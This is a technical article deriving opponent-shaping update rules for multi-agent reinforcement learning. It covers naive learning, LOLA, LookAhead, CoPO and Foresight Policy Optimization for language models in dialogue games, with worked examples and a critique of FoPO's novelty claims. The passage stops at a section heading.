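# Forward-influence objectives in multi-agent policy optimisation

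## How one learning agent changes what another learns

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, but its reward also depends on what the others do. When two agents train by playing each other, agent 1's behaviour is part of the experience agent 2 learns from, and agent 2's next update changes how much reward agent 1 can get later. Standard training methods ignore this feedback loop. Opponent-shaping methods use it by having an agent choose its updates or actions to steer what the other agent learns.

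A forward-influence objective belongs to this family. It adds a correction to an agent's ordinary update to account for how the agent's present behaviour will change the other agent's next update and thereby the first agent's own later reward. It is intended to do this with little computation, without differentiating through the other agent's gradient computation. Researchers call the other agent an opponent, a co-player or a peer. "Counterpart" covers all of these, whether or not the agents' interests conflict.

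### Policies, returns and gradients

A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Its parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. When a language model plays a dialogue game, the state is the conversation so far and an action is the next reply. The return is the weighted sum of the rewards over an episode, where a reward that arrives after $t$ steps has weight $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below one, so later rewards count for less.

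With two agents, each agent's expected return depends on both sets of parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Agent 1's expected return is $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, and agent 2's is $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. $\nabla_1$ is the derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ with $\theta_2$ held constant, and $\nabla_2$ is the derivative with respect to $\theta_2$ with $\theta_1$ held constant.

Agent 1 would like to move $\theta_1$ in the direction $\nabla_1 V_1$, but it usually has no formula for $V_1$, only a record of games played. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction from that record. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimator as

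$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

an average over the $N$ sampled steps. The factor $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage: how much better the action $a_t$ turned out than the policy's average from the same state. Suppose a state usually leads to a return of 7 and the chosen action led to 5. The advantage is −2, and the update makes that action less likely even though it earned something. Comparing against the state's average leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate much less noisy.

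The estimator is only good for one step. Once the policy has moved, the old games no longer come from it, and Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on the same batch often produce destructively large updates. Their remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), starts from the likelihood ratio

$$r_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which compares how likely the sampled action is under the new policy $\pi_\theta$ and under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that played the games. It equals one before any update. PPO then maximises

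$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(r_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If an action had a positive advantage, the objective rises as the action becomes more likely, up to a ratio of 1.2, and is flat after that. If the advantage was negative, it is flat once the ratio drops below 0.8. The minimum matters when the policy has drifted the wrong way: there the unclipped term applies, and the sample still pulls the policy back.

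Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that although clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio, the ratio can still leave the range.

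At the old policy, PPO's probability ratio is one and its gradient equals the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$, so PPO's first step on each batch points in the ordinary policy-gradient direction. Arguments about $\nabla_1 V_1$ therefore also apply to PPO, at least until clipping takes effect.

### Why two naive learners usually defect

A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the counterpart as fixed. Its update is

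$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_1 V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size. Two PPO agents training against each other are naive learners in this sense, with fancier machinery. The assumption that the counterpart is fixed is false whenever the counterpart also learns, and the standard demonstration of what goes wrong is the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives each player −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting is better by one point whatever the other player does, so in a single round mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Other papers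 use different payoffs for the same game. For example, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector 5, so raw scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

Repeating the game lets players respond to earlier moves. The best-known responsive strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 per round, compared with −2 for two unconditional defectors. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, including tit-for-tat, so its rules do not force a bad result. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a policy of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Across 50 training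 runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners earned an average reward of −1.98 per round, which means both defected almost all the time.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study a version of the game simple enough to work out by hand why the learning agents miss the better outcome. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$, with $b > c$. Each player's strategy consists of two numbers: $p$, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and $q$, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. The difference $k = p - q$ is the player's degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, which ignore what the other player did.

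Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the long-run rates at which the two players cooperate. Agent 2 cooperates at the rate $q_2$ after defections and more often, by $k_2$, after cooperation, which gives $x_2 = q_2 + k_2 x_1$. Agent 1's payoff per round is $b x_2 - c x_1$. If agent 1 cooperates a little more, it pays $c$ per unit and gets back $b k_2$, so its payoff changes at the rate

$$b k_2 - c.$$

Cooperating more increases a learner's return only if its counterpart's reciprocity exceeds $c/b$. Foerster and colleagues' payoffs are this game with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, shifted down by two points, so the threshold is one half (ignoring discounting). If an untrained counterpart's $p$ and $q$ are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, its reciprocity exceeds one half only one time in eight. Otherwise, a naive learner's gradient lowers both of its own cooperation probabilities.

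By the same formula, agent 1's reciprocity $k_1$ has no effect on whether agent 1 should currently cooperate more, but it determines whether agent 2 should. Agent 2's payoff rises with its own cooperation exactly when $k_1$ is above one half, so agent 1 could reverse the direction in which agent 2 learns by raising $k_1$ above that threshold. The naive gradient $\nabla_1 V_1$ omits this effect because it is computed with $\theta_2$ held fixed.

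Naive gradient learners that defect in isolated pairs can learn to cooperate in a large population if their learning rates vary. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 naive learners, each playing all the others, at the same cost-benefit ratio of one half. Everyone ended up defecting when learning rates were equal, but with varied rates the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. This happened because slow learners kept their high reciprocity through the early collapse. An isolated pair ended in mutual defection even with noise added to the updates. Using larger models doesn't by itself prevent defection either. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models that condition on the whole history of play, and the ones that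 met only another learning agent also collapsed into defection.

Matching pennies is another game that comes up often in this literature. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time, and naive learners fail to settle there.

The Coin Game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a grid. A red agent and a blue agent each earn one point for picking up any coin, but an agent loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Two agents that pick up every coin they can average zero points, so cooperation means leaving the other agent's coins.

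### Looking one update ahead

The obvious repair is to stop evaluating agent 1's policy against the counterpart as it is, and to evaluate it against the counterpart as it will be after its next update. Foerster and colleagues do this with the one-step objective

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_2 V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

The formula for $\Delta\theta_2$ assumes the counterpart is a naive learner with step size $\eta$. It also assumes agent 1 knows the counterpart's parameters and payoffs, or has a decent model of them.

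If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion in the second argument gives

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_2 V_1 = V_1 + \eta\, (\nabla_2 V_2)^\top \nabla_2 V_1,$$

with everything on the right taken at the current $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. The added piece is an inner product of two directions in the counterpart's parameter space: the direction in which the counterpart is about to move, and the direction in which agent 1 would like it to move. It is positive when the two agree.

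Agent 1 now differentiates with respect to $\theta_1$. The first piece gives $\nabla_1 V_1$. In the inner product both factors depend on $\theta_1$, so the product rule applies. For a single parameter $\theta_{1,i}$ of agent 1, with the sum running over the counterpart's parameters $\theta_{2,j}$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_{1,i}} \sum_j \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_{2,j}} \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_{2,j}} = \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_{1,i}\, \partial \theta_{2,j}} \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_{2,j}} + \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 V_1}{\partial \theta_{1,i}\, \partial \theta_{2,j}} \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_{2,j}}.$$

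Let $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V$ denote the matrix of mixed second derivatives, with a row for each parameter of agent 1 and a column for each parameter of agent 2. The whole gradient is then

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1 V_1}_{\text{own-gradient}} + \underbrace{\eta\, (\nabla_1 \nabla_2 V_2)\, \nabla_2 V_1}_{\text{shaping}} + \underbrace{\eta\, (\nabla_1 \nabla_2 V_1)\, \nabla_2 V_2}_{\text{anticipation}}.$$

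The chain rule gives the same result and shows more clearly where the two corrections come from. Agent 1's parameters enter $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$ twice, once directly and once through $\Delta\theta_2$. The direct dependence contributes $\nabla_1 V_1$ evaluated at the counterpart's new parameters, and expanding that around the old ones yields the own-gradient term plus the anticipation term. The dependence through $\Delta\theta_2$ contributes the shaping term, which is the product of $\eta\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$, the rate at which $\theta_1$ changes the counterpart's step, and $\nabla_2 V_1$, the rate at which that step changes agent 1's value. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, prove a general version in which the counterpart's parameters are replaced by any internal state that updates differentiably, such as its beliefs.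 The gradient again splits into a direct part and a part that runs through the counterpart's state.

The own-gradient term rewards doing well against the counterpart as it stands. It is all that a naive learner has.

The shaping term rewards forward influence, which is behaviour that turns the counterpart's next update in a direction that benefits agent 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 always gains when agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2's gradient points towards cooperation when agent 1 is reciprocal enough. The term therefore gives agent 1 an incentive to reciprocate that the naive gradient lacks. When Foerster and colleagues added the shaping term to both agents' own gradients, the average reward rose from −1.98 to −1.06 per round, and the agents mostly played tit-for-tat. A shaping agent still pursues only its own reward. Against a naive learner, it earned −1.28 and its counterpart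 −1.54, so both did better than a pair of naive learners, but the shaping agent gained more.

The anticipation term rewards an agent for adapting to its counterpart's expected update while treating that update as fixed. If agent 2 is about to reciprocate less, agent 1 should cooperate less too. *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (Zhang and Lesser, 2010) proposed a rule of this kind years before anyone formulated the shaping term. Each player computes its gradient against a forecast of the other's strategy but does not try to influence that strategy.

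A single round of matching pennies is small enough to see all three terms at once. Let $u$ be agent 1's lean towards heads, running from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and let $v$ be the counterpart's. If agent 1 is the player who wants a match, then $V_1 = uv$ and $V_2 = -uv$. The counterpart's next step is $-\eta u$, so the one-step objective is $u(v - \eta u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is

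$$v - \eta u - \eta u.$$

The $v$ is the own-gradient term. One $-\eta u$ is the shaping term (leaning towards heads teaches the counterpart to play tails), and the other is the anticipation term (the counterpart is already on its way to tails, so lean less). Both pull agent 1 back towards even odds. Without them there is only the $v$. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show that naive learners in a game of this form circle the equilibrium and drift outwards, the squared distance growing by a factor of $1 + \alpha^2$ at each step of size $\alpha$. (They write their formulas with losses in place of returns, which flips the signs.)

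The shaping and anticipation terms coincide here because their formulas become the same expression when $V_2 = -V_1$. They also coincide when $V_2 = V_1$, meaning the agents share every reward. So in a purely competitive or purely cooperative game, dropping one term halves the correction without changing its direction. The two terms can point in different directions only when the agents' interests partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

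### Which terms to keep

Published rules differ in which of these terms they keep. Zhang and Lesser's rule, which Letcher and colleagues named LookAhead, has no shaping term. The original version of Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) has no anticipation term because Foerster and colleagues treated the agent's sensitivity to the counterpart, $\nabla_2 V_1$, as independent of $\theta_1$. They left the effect of that truncation for future work. Later versions restore the anticipation term. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), a rule designed for language models that makes the same truncation and so keeps the same terms as the original LOLA.

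| Rule | Own-gradient | Shaping | Anticipation | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | yes | no | no | Foerster and colleagues |
| LookAhead | yes | no | yes | Zhang and Lesser |
| LOLA, original | yes | yes | no | Foerster and colleagues |
| LOLA, full | yes | yes | yes | Letcher and colleagues |
| FoPO | yes | yes | no | Wang and colleagues |

In FoPO, the coefficient $\eta$ is also called the foresight weight because it sets how much the influence correction counts relative to the ordinary policy gradient.

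Researchers disagree about how an agent should account for its influence on a counterpart's learning, and four views have emerged. Wang and colleagues count only the forward influence, because they consider it the strategically important part and because a truncated update takes little enough compute to use with large language models. Letcher and colleagues differentiate through the counterpart's whole update and keep every term, because they found the anticipation term essential to stable learning. A third group, which Weis and colleagues describe as extending the time horizon over many of the counterpart's updates, does not model the learning step and instead judges the agent's influence by its long-run returns. A fourth group, described by Sane and colleagues, works through the counterpart's values and advantages, so that an agent steers its counterpart by changing how much each action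 is worth to it.

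## The case for counting only the forward influence

PPO improves one speaker's policy and treats the other side of the conversation as given. Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves out what makes reasoning strategic, which is foreseeing a counterpart's reaction and choosing with it in mind. LOLA and related methods account for the reaction, but Wang and colleagues consider their second derivatives too computationally demanding for a large network. FoPO, which they published at ACL in July 2026, adds a correction to PPO that takes less computation and counts only the forward influence.

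Training uses two dialogue games. In Cooperative RSA, a speaker knows the target object and reveals one of its features per turn, while a listener narrows down a list of candidates. Both players get the same reward, which is higher when they need fewer turns. (The name comes from Rational Speech Acts, a probabilistic model of how people choose and interpret words.) In Competitive Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to make a defender say it. The defender wins by guessing the word before saying it by accident. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 in a tie.

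One language model plays both agents under different prompts, and each action is a whole reply. Agent 1 speaks at turn $t$ and agent 2 answers at turn $t+1$. The reward comes only at the end of the dialogue, so Wang and colleagues pass it backwards, giving each reply 0.8 times the reward of the same agent's next reply. Later replies therefore carry more weight.

### From the foresight gain to the truncated update

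Let $\mathcal{O}_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be agent 1's surrogate objective, the quantity that PPO maximises in place of the true return $V_1$. Ordinary PPO raises it by changing $\theta_1$ alone. Wang and colleagues begin instead from what they call the foresight gain,

$$\mathcal{O}_1(\theta,\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

which is agent 1's objective once the counterpart has taken its next learning step. This is the one-step objective with a surrogate in place of the return. Both slots hold the same $\theta$ because both roles use the same weights. In reality a step by the counterpart therefore moves agent 1 as well, a complication that the derivation sets aside by keeping the two slots apart.

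The counterpart follows the gradient of its own surrogate objective, scaled by the foresight weight, so its step is $\Delta\theta = \eta\, \nabla_2 \mathcal{O}_2$. For a small step, the same first-order Taylor expansion as before turns agent 1's objective into

$$\mathcal{O}_1 + \eta\, (\nabla_2 \mathcal{O}_2)^\top \nabla_2 \mathcal{O}_1.$$

The last move is to differentiate with respect to agent 1's slot. Here Wang and colleagues truncate: they differentiate only $\nabla_2\mathcal{O}_2$ and hold $\nabla_2 \mathcal{O}_1$ constant. With learning rate $\alpha$, their update is

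$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_1 \mathcal{O}_1 + \alpha\eta\, (\nabla_1 \nabla_2 \mathcal{O}_2)\, \nabla_2 \mathcal{O}_1,$$

with every derivative taken at $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = \theta$. The missing piece is the anticipation term, $\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2\mathcal{O}_1)\,\nabla_2\mathcal{O}_2$.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the anticipation term. Doing so keeps the focus on the shaping term, which is the part that carries the forward influence, and it avoids computing the mixed second derivative of $\mathcal{O}_1$.

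The argument that truncation saves computation is incomplete. The shaping term still contains the mixed second derivative of $\mathcal{O}_2$, which, for a network with billions of parameters, is just as large as the one the truncation removed. Wang and colleagues correctly write that they avoid backpropagating through the counterpart's gradient computation, but they can do so because of the form of the surrogate objective, not because of the truncation.

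### Why first-order gradients are enough

PPO weights each recorded reply by a likelihood ratio. Let $r_1$ be the ratio for agent 1's reply at turn $t$ and $r_2$ the ratio for agent 2's answer at turn $t+1$, with advantages $\hat A_1$ and $\hat A_2$. The main text of the FoPO paper defines the two objectives as

$$\mathcal{O}_1 = r_1 \hat A_1, \qquad \mathcal{O}_2 = r_2 \hat A_2.$$

Taken literally, these definitions make the correction zero. The product $r_1 \hat A_1$ contains only agent 1's policy, so its derivative with respect to $\theta_2$ is zero. The mixed derivative of $r_2 \hat A_2$ is zero for the same reason.

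The appendix to the paper has a table interpreting each term of the update, and there Wang and colleagues use a different objective, with a joint ratio:

$$\mathcal{O}_1 = r_1 r_2 \hat A_1, \qquad \mathcal{O}_2 = r_1 r_2 \hat A_2.$$

The derivation requires the joint ratio, which is also the more sensible choice. Agent 1's advantage comes from a dialogue in which the counterpart gave a particular answer. If the counterpart's policy changes so that this answer becomes rarer, the dialogue is weaker evidence of what agent 1 can expect and should get less weight. The joint ratio reduces the weight because it divides the probability of the pair of replies under the new policies by its probability under the old ones.

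Each agent's parameters appear in exactly one factor of the joint ratio. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_2$ affects only $r_2$, and differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ affects only $r_1$, so

$$\nabla_1 \nabla_2\, (r_1 r_2 \hat A_2) = \hat A_2\, \nabla r_1\, (\nabla r_2)^\top.$$

The mixed second derivative has become a product of two first-order gradients, each of which takes one ordinary backward pass. For a model with eight billion parameters the matrix on the right would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, but a program never has to write it out. The update only needs the matrix multiplied by $\nabla_2\mathcal{O}_1 = r_1 \hat A_1 \nabla r_2$ (taking $r_2$ as a variable and everything else as given), and that product is

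$$\hat A_2\, \nabla r_1\, (\nabla r_2)^\top (r_1 \hat A_1 \nabla r_2) = r_1 \hat A_1 \hat A_2\, \lVert \nabla r_2 \rVert^2\, \nabla r_1.$$

This is the vector $\nabla r_1$ multiplied by a number.

In the notation of the FoPO paper, the full update reads

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla (r_1 \hat A_1) - \alpha\beta\, \nabla \text{KL} + \alpha\eta\, \underbrace{(r_1 \hat A_1 \nabla r_2)^\top}_{\text{sensitivity to the counterpart}}\ \underbrace{(\nabla r_1\, \nabla r_2\, \hat A_2)}_{\text{influence on the counterpart}}.$$

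The KL term penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one, with $\beta = 0.1$. The advantages are PPO's clipped advantages. Wang and colleagues treat them as constants when differentiating, which is exact as long as neither ratio has reached its clipping limit.

The last product in this formula is easy to implement incorrectly because the notation does not show which gradient in the influence bracket the sensitivity bracket multiplies. The derivation pairs the two derivatives with respect to $\theta_2$, so $\nabla r_2$ multiplies $\nabla r_2$. If the two agents had networks of different sizes, the wrong pairing would produce an error. With shared weights, all these gradients have the same length, so a program with the wrong pairing would run without an error.

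The anticipation term factors in the same way, since $\nabla_1\nabla_2(r_1 r_2 \hat A_1) = \hat A_1 \nabla r_1 (\nabla r_2)^\top$. Keeping it would not have required second derivatives either. For a single pair of replies, it equals the shaping term, so restoring it would only double the correction, though this need not hold for averages over many dialogues. The case for the truncation must therefore rest on the argument about focus.

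### The correction in numbers

The smallest possible example has one parameter per role. Suppose each agent chooses between two replies, and the probability of the reply it gave is the sigmoid $\sigma(\theta_i) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$. Both parameters are zero, so both probabilities are 0.5. The dialogue went well for both agents ($\hat A_1 = \hat A_2 = 1$), and $\eta = 0.1$.

The slope of the sigmoid at zero is 0.25. Each ratio is the new probability divided by the old one, so its slope is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, and the ratio itself is still 1. This gives:

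- own-gradient term: $\hat A_1 \nabla r_1 = 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$
- sensitivity to the counterpart: $r_1 \hat A_1 \nabla r_2 = 1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$
- influence on the counterpart: $\hat A_2 \nabla r_1 \nabla r_2 = 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$
- correction: $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.0125$

The update to agent 1's parameter is 0.5125 instead of 0.5 (before multiplying by the learning rate). Changing the signs of the advantages gives the other cases.

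| Agent 1's advantage | Counterpart's advantage | Own gradient | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.5125 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.0125 | 0.4875 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.0125 | −0.5125 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.0125 | −0.4875 |

The correction has the sign of the product of the two advantages, which makes sense if we think of agent 1 as teaching the counterpart. When both advantages are positive, the counterpart is about to learn to repeat an answer that helps agent 1. When both are negative, it is about to drop an answer that hurts agent 1. Agent 1 benefits from what the counterpart learns in both cases, so it should create the same situation more often. When only agent 1 gained, the counterpart is about to drop an answer that helps agent 1, and when only the counterpart gained, it is about to repeat one that hurts agent 1, so in these cases agent 1 should create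 the situation less often.

Written out for a pair of replies, agent 1's own gradient and the correction combine into

$$\hat A_1 \nabla r_1 \left(1 + \eta\, r_1 \hat A_2\, \lVert \nabla r_2 \rVert^2 \right).$$

So on each pair, FoPO multiplies PPO's step by a factor that is above one if the counterpart's answer was better than average for the counterpart, and below one if it was worse.

In Cooperative RSA both players get the same reward, so their advantages normally have the same sign, and the correction makes agent 1's reply more likely whether the dialogue succeeded or failed. In Competitive Taboo the advantages normally have opposite signs, and the correction makes agent 1's reply less likely whether it wins or loses. This holds if the code multiplies gradients pair by pair, as the formula does. Averaging each gradient over many dialogues before multiplying would give a different correction.

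In the example, $\eta = 0.1$ makes the correction 2.5% of agent 1's own gradient, not 10%, because $\eta$ is multiplied by $\lVert\nabla r_2\rVert^2$, which is 0.25. In a language model, that squared length is a sum over billions of parameters and could be far larger. If $\eta \lVert\nabla r_2\rVert^2$ exceeds one, a counterpart advantage of −1 is enough to reverse agent 1's own update.

### Which turns the correction connects

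FoPO multiplies the gradient of agent 1's reply at turn $t$ by the gradient of the counterpart's answer at turn $t+1$, and it goes no further. The return of a dialogue depends on every turn, so the exact mixed derivative contains many more products. Foerster and colleagues gave an estimator for it:

$$\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \rho_{2,t} \left(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_1 \log \pi_1(a_l \mid s_l)\right)\left(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_2 \log \pi_2(a_l \mid s_l)\right)^{\!\top}\right],$$

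where $\rho_{2,t}$ is agent 2's reward at turn $t$. Each reward multiplies the summed gradients of everything both agents did up to that point. In a dialogue of ten alternating turns with a reward at the end, that makes 25 products, one for each of agent 1's five replies combined with each of agent 2's five. FoPO's correction for agent 1 keeps the five in which agent 2 directly answers agent 1.

*Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020), the other work from which FoPO borrows, contains a theorem that helps show what the missing products do. The theorem splits the mixed derivative into three sums. The first pairs actions that both players take at the same moment, which doesn't happen in alternating dialogue. The second pairs player 1's earlier actions with player 2's later reaction, and the third pairs player 2's earlier actions with player 1's later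 reaction.

FoPO's correction includes only products that pair a reply by agent 1 with agent 2's next reply, so it captures only the influence agent 1 has by setting up that next reply. It omits the products that pair a move by agent 2 with agent 1's later response, which are the ones behind reciprocity. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, for example, agent 1 encourages agent 2 to cooperate by answering cooperation with cooperation, so that agent 2's earlier move earns more. FoPO's correction misses this influence, which agent 1 has by rewarding or punishing what agent 2 did before.

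This omission may not matter much in the two training games. An attacker in Taboo succeeds by asking a question that draws out the secret word, and a speaker in Cooperative RSA succeeds by choosing a clue that the listener can use, so most of the influence in both games lies in setting up the next reply. The backward-passed rewards also help, because the counterpart's advantage at turn $t+1$ reflects how the whole dialogue ended, even though the correction ignores what the counterpart will learn about its later replies. The omission would be serious in repeated bargaining, where outcomes depend heavily on threats and promises.

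### Implementation and cost

Wang and colleagues train each model in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it the rules of the games from example dialogues. The model then plays against itself to produce new dialogues. Reinforcement learning runs offline on these recorded dialogues, because playing new games for every update would be slow when the reward comes only at the end. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B with a batch size of 16 on four 48-gigabyte graphics cards. The reinforcement stage used about 3,000 Cooperative RSA dialogues and 9,000 Taboo dialogues. Neither PPO nor FoPO has a critic (a second network that predicts returns) in these experiments.

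An ordinary PPO implementation makes one backward pass per update. FoPO replaces it with four separate gradient calls, consistent with its formula, which contains the gradients of agent 1's objective, $r_1$, $r_2$ and the counterpart's objective. The program clears the stored computation after each call, so it uses about as much memory as PPO, but training takes 3 to 3.5 times as long. In the same experiments, ArCHer, a hierarchical method that learns a separate value function over whole utterances, took about eight times as long as PPO and needed about twice the memory at its peak.

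Wang and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.1$ by training several variants of the Llama model on a smaller dataset and testing each in games with the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. Rewards in Cooperative RSA were fairly stable for $\eta$ between 0.05 and 0.5, and the win rate in Taboo peaked at 0.1.

A slowdown of about three times is manageable, so FoPO can run at this scale, as promised. It is less clear that earlier methods could not. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) also calls LOLA impractical for language models, because the resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters. That is true of a program that stores the full matrix of mixed derivatives, but there are two ways to avoid storing it.

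One way to avoid computing the full matrix of second derivatives is to compute only its product with a vector, which automatic differentiation can do directly. Prajapat and colleagues did this and reported 1.5 times extra computation per batch compared with ordinary gradient learning. Their networks were small, though, and the method still differentiates twice, so it must keep the first backward pass in memory, which is a real burden for a model with billions of parameters. The other way is to use products of first-order gradients. Foerster and colleagues already did this in the sampled version of LOLA, whose estimator contains no second derivative of any network. At the old policy, the gradient of a likelihood ratio equals the gradient of the log-probability, so each product in FoPO is the same kind as a product in that estimator.

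The sampled version of LOLA needed a lot of data. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes, even though their policies were no larger than a recurrent network with 32 hidden units. Prajapat and colleagues also warn that the plain sampled estimate has high variance. FoPO uses batches of 16, so it takes little computation to run, but its estimate of the influence is much noisier.

### What is new in FoPO

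Wang and colleagues write that FoPO, unlike "prior opponent modeling approaches" such as LOLA and Competitive Policy Optimization (CoPO), deliberately cuts the dependence of $\nabla_2\mathcal{O}_1$ on $\theta_1$.

For LOLA this is wrong. The original rule, with step size $\delta$ for the agent and $\eta$ for the counterpart, is

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\, (\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2)\, \nabla_2 V_1.$$

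Replacing $V$ with $\mathcal{O}$ and $\delta$ with $\alpha$ turns this into FoPO's truncated update. Foerster and colleagues openly made the same truncation for much the same reason, since LOLA aims to shape the direction in which the counterpart learns. The contrast with LOLA would hold for later versions, but Wang and colleagues cite the original.

The claim is correct in form for CoPO. Prajapat and colleagues study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They approximate the game near the current parameters by a function that is linear in each player's step, and solve for the pair of steps that are best responses to each other. Each player takes the other's step as given, so the interaction enters through the mixed derivative of the player's own objective, which FoPO cuts. But in a zero-sum game the shaping and anticipation terms are the same expression, so CoPO's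 correction agrees with FoPO's truncated correction to first order.

Solving for mutual best responses amounts to summing an infinite series of reasoning steps (I expect you to update, you expect me to expect this, and so on). Prajapat and colleagues show that naive learning uses the first term of the series and LOLA uses the first two. FoPO also stops after the second term. The later terms do seem to help in competitive play, as CoPO agents won 72% of their matches against LOLA agents in a simulated soccer game.

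The novelty must then lie in how FoPO applies the rule. FoPO differs from the original LOLA in three ways. It replaces the plain expected return with PPO's clipped surrogate objective, so it can reuse recorded dialogues for several updates. It uses one set of weights for both agents, whereas LOLA's derivation gives each agent its own. Finally, its models have 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Each of these changes has a precedent. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had already added an opponent-shaping term, built from the two agents' advantages, to a surrogate closely modelled on PPO's. One version of CoPO uses a surrogate over both players' policies, which limits how far each update can move them. Prajapat and colleagues treat self-play with a single network as a special case of their method.

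Before FoPO, other work had already applied opponent shaping to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model to steer a learning counterpart in repeated matrix games, where each action was a single token. Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models that negotiate in free text, also in self-play. Neither method computes the counterpart's next gradient step, as LOLA does. FoPO applies that part of LOLA to models of this size, in dialogue games where each action is a whole reply.

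Because FoPO and LOLA share a truncated update, later findings about LOLA's stability and the drawbacks of its missing term are also evidence about FoPO, at least where neighbouring replies account for most of the influence.

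## The case for differentiating through the counterpart's whole update

Wang and colleagues drop the anticipation term to keep the focus on influence. In 2018, Letcher and colleagues kept both terms, calling them key to stable opponent shaping. Their argument starts from the points where learning should stop.

### What the anticipation term protects

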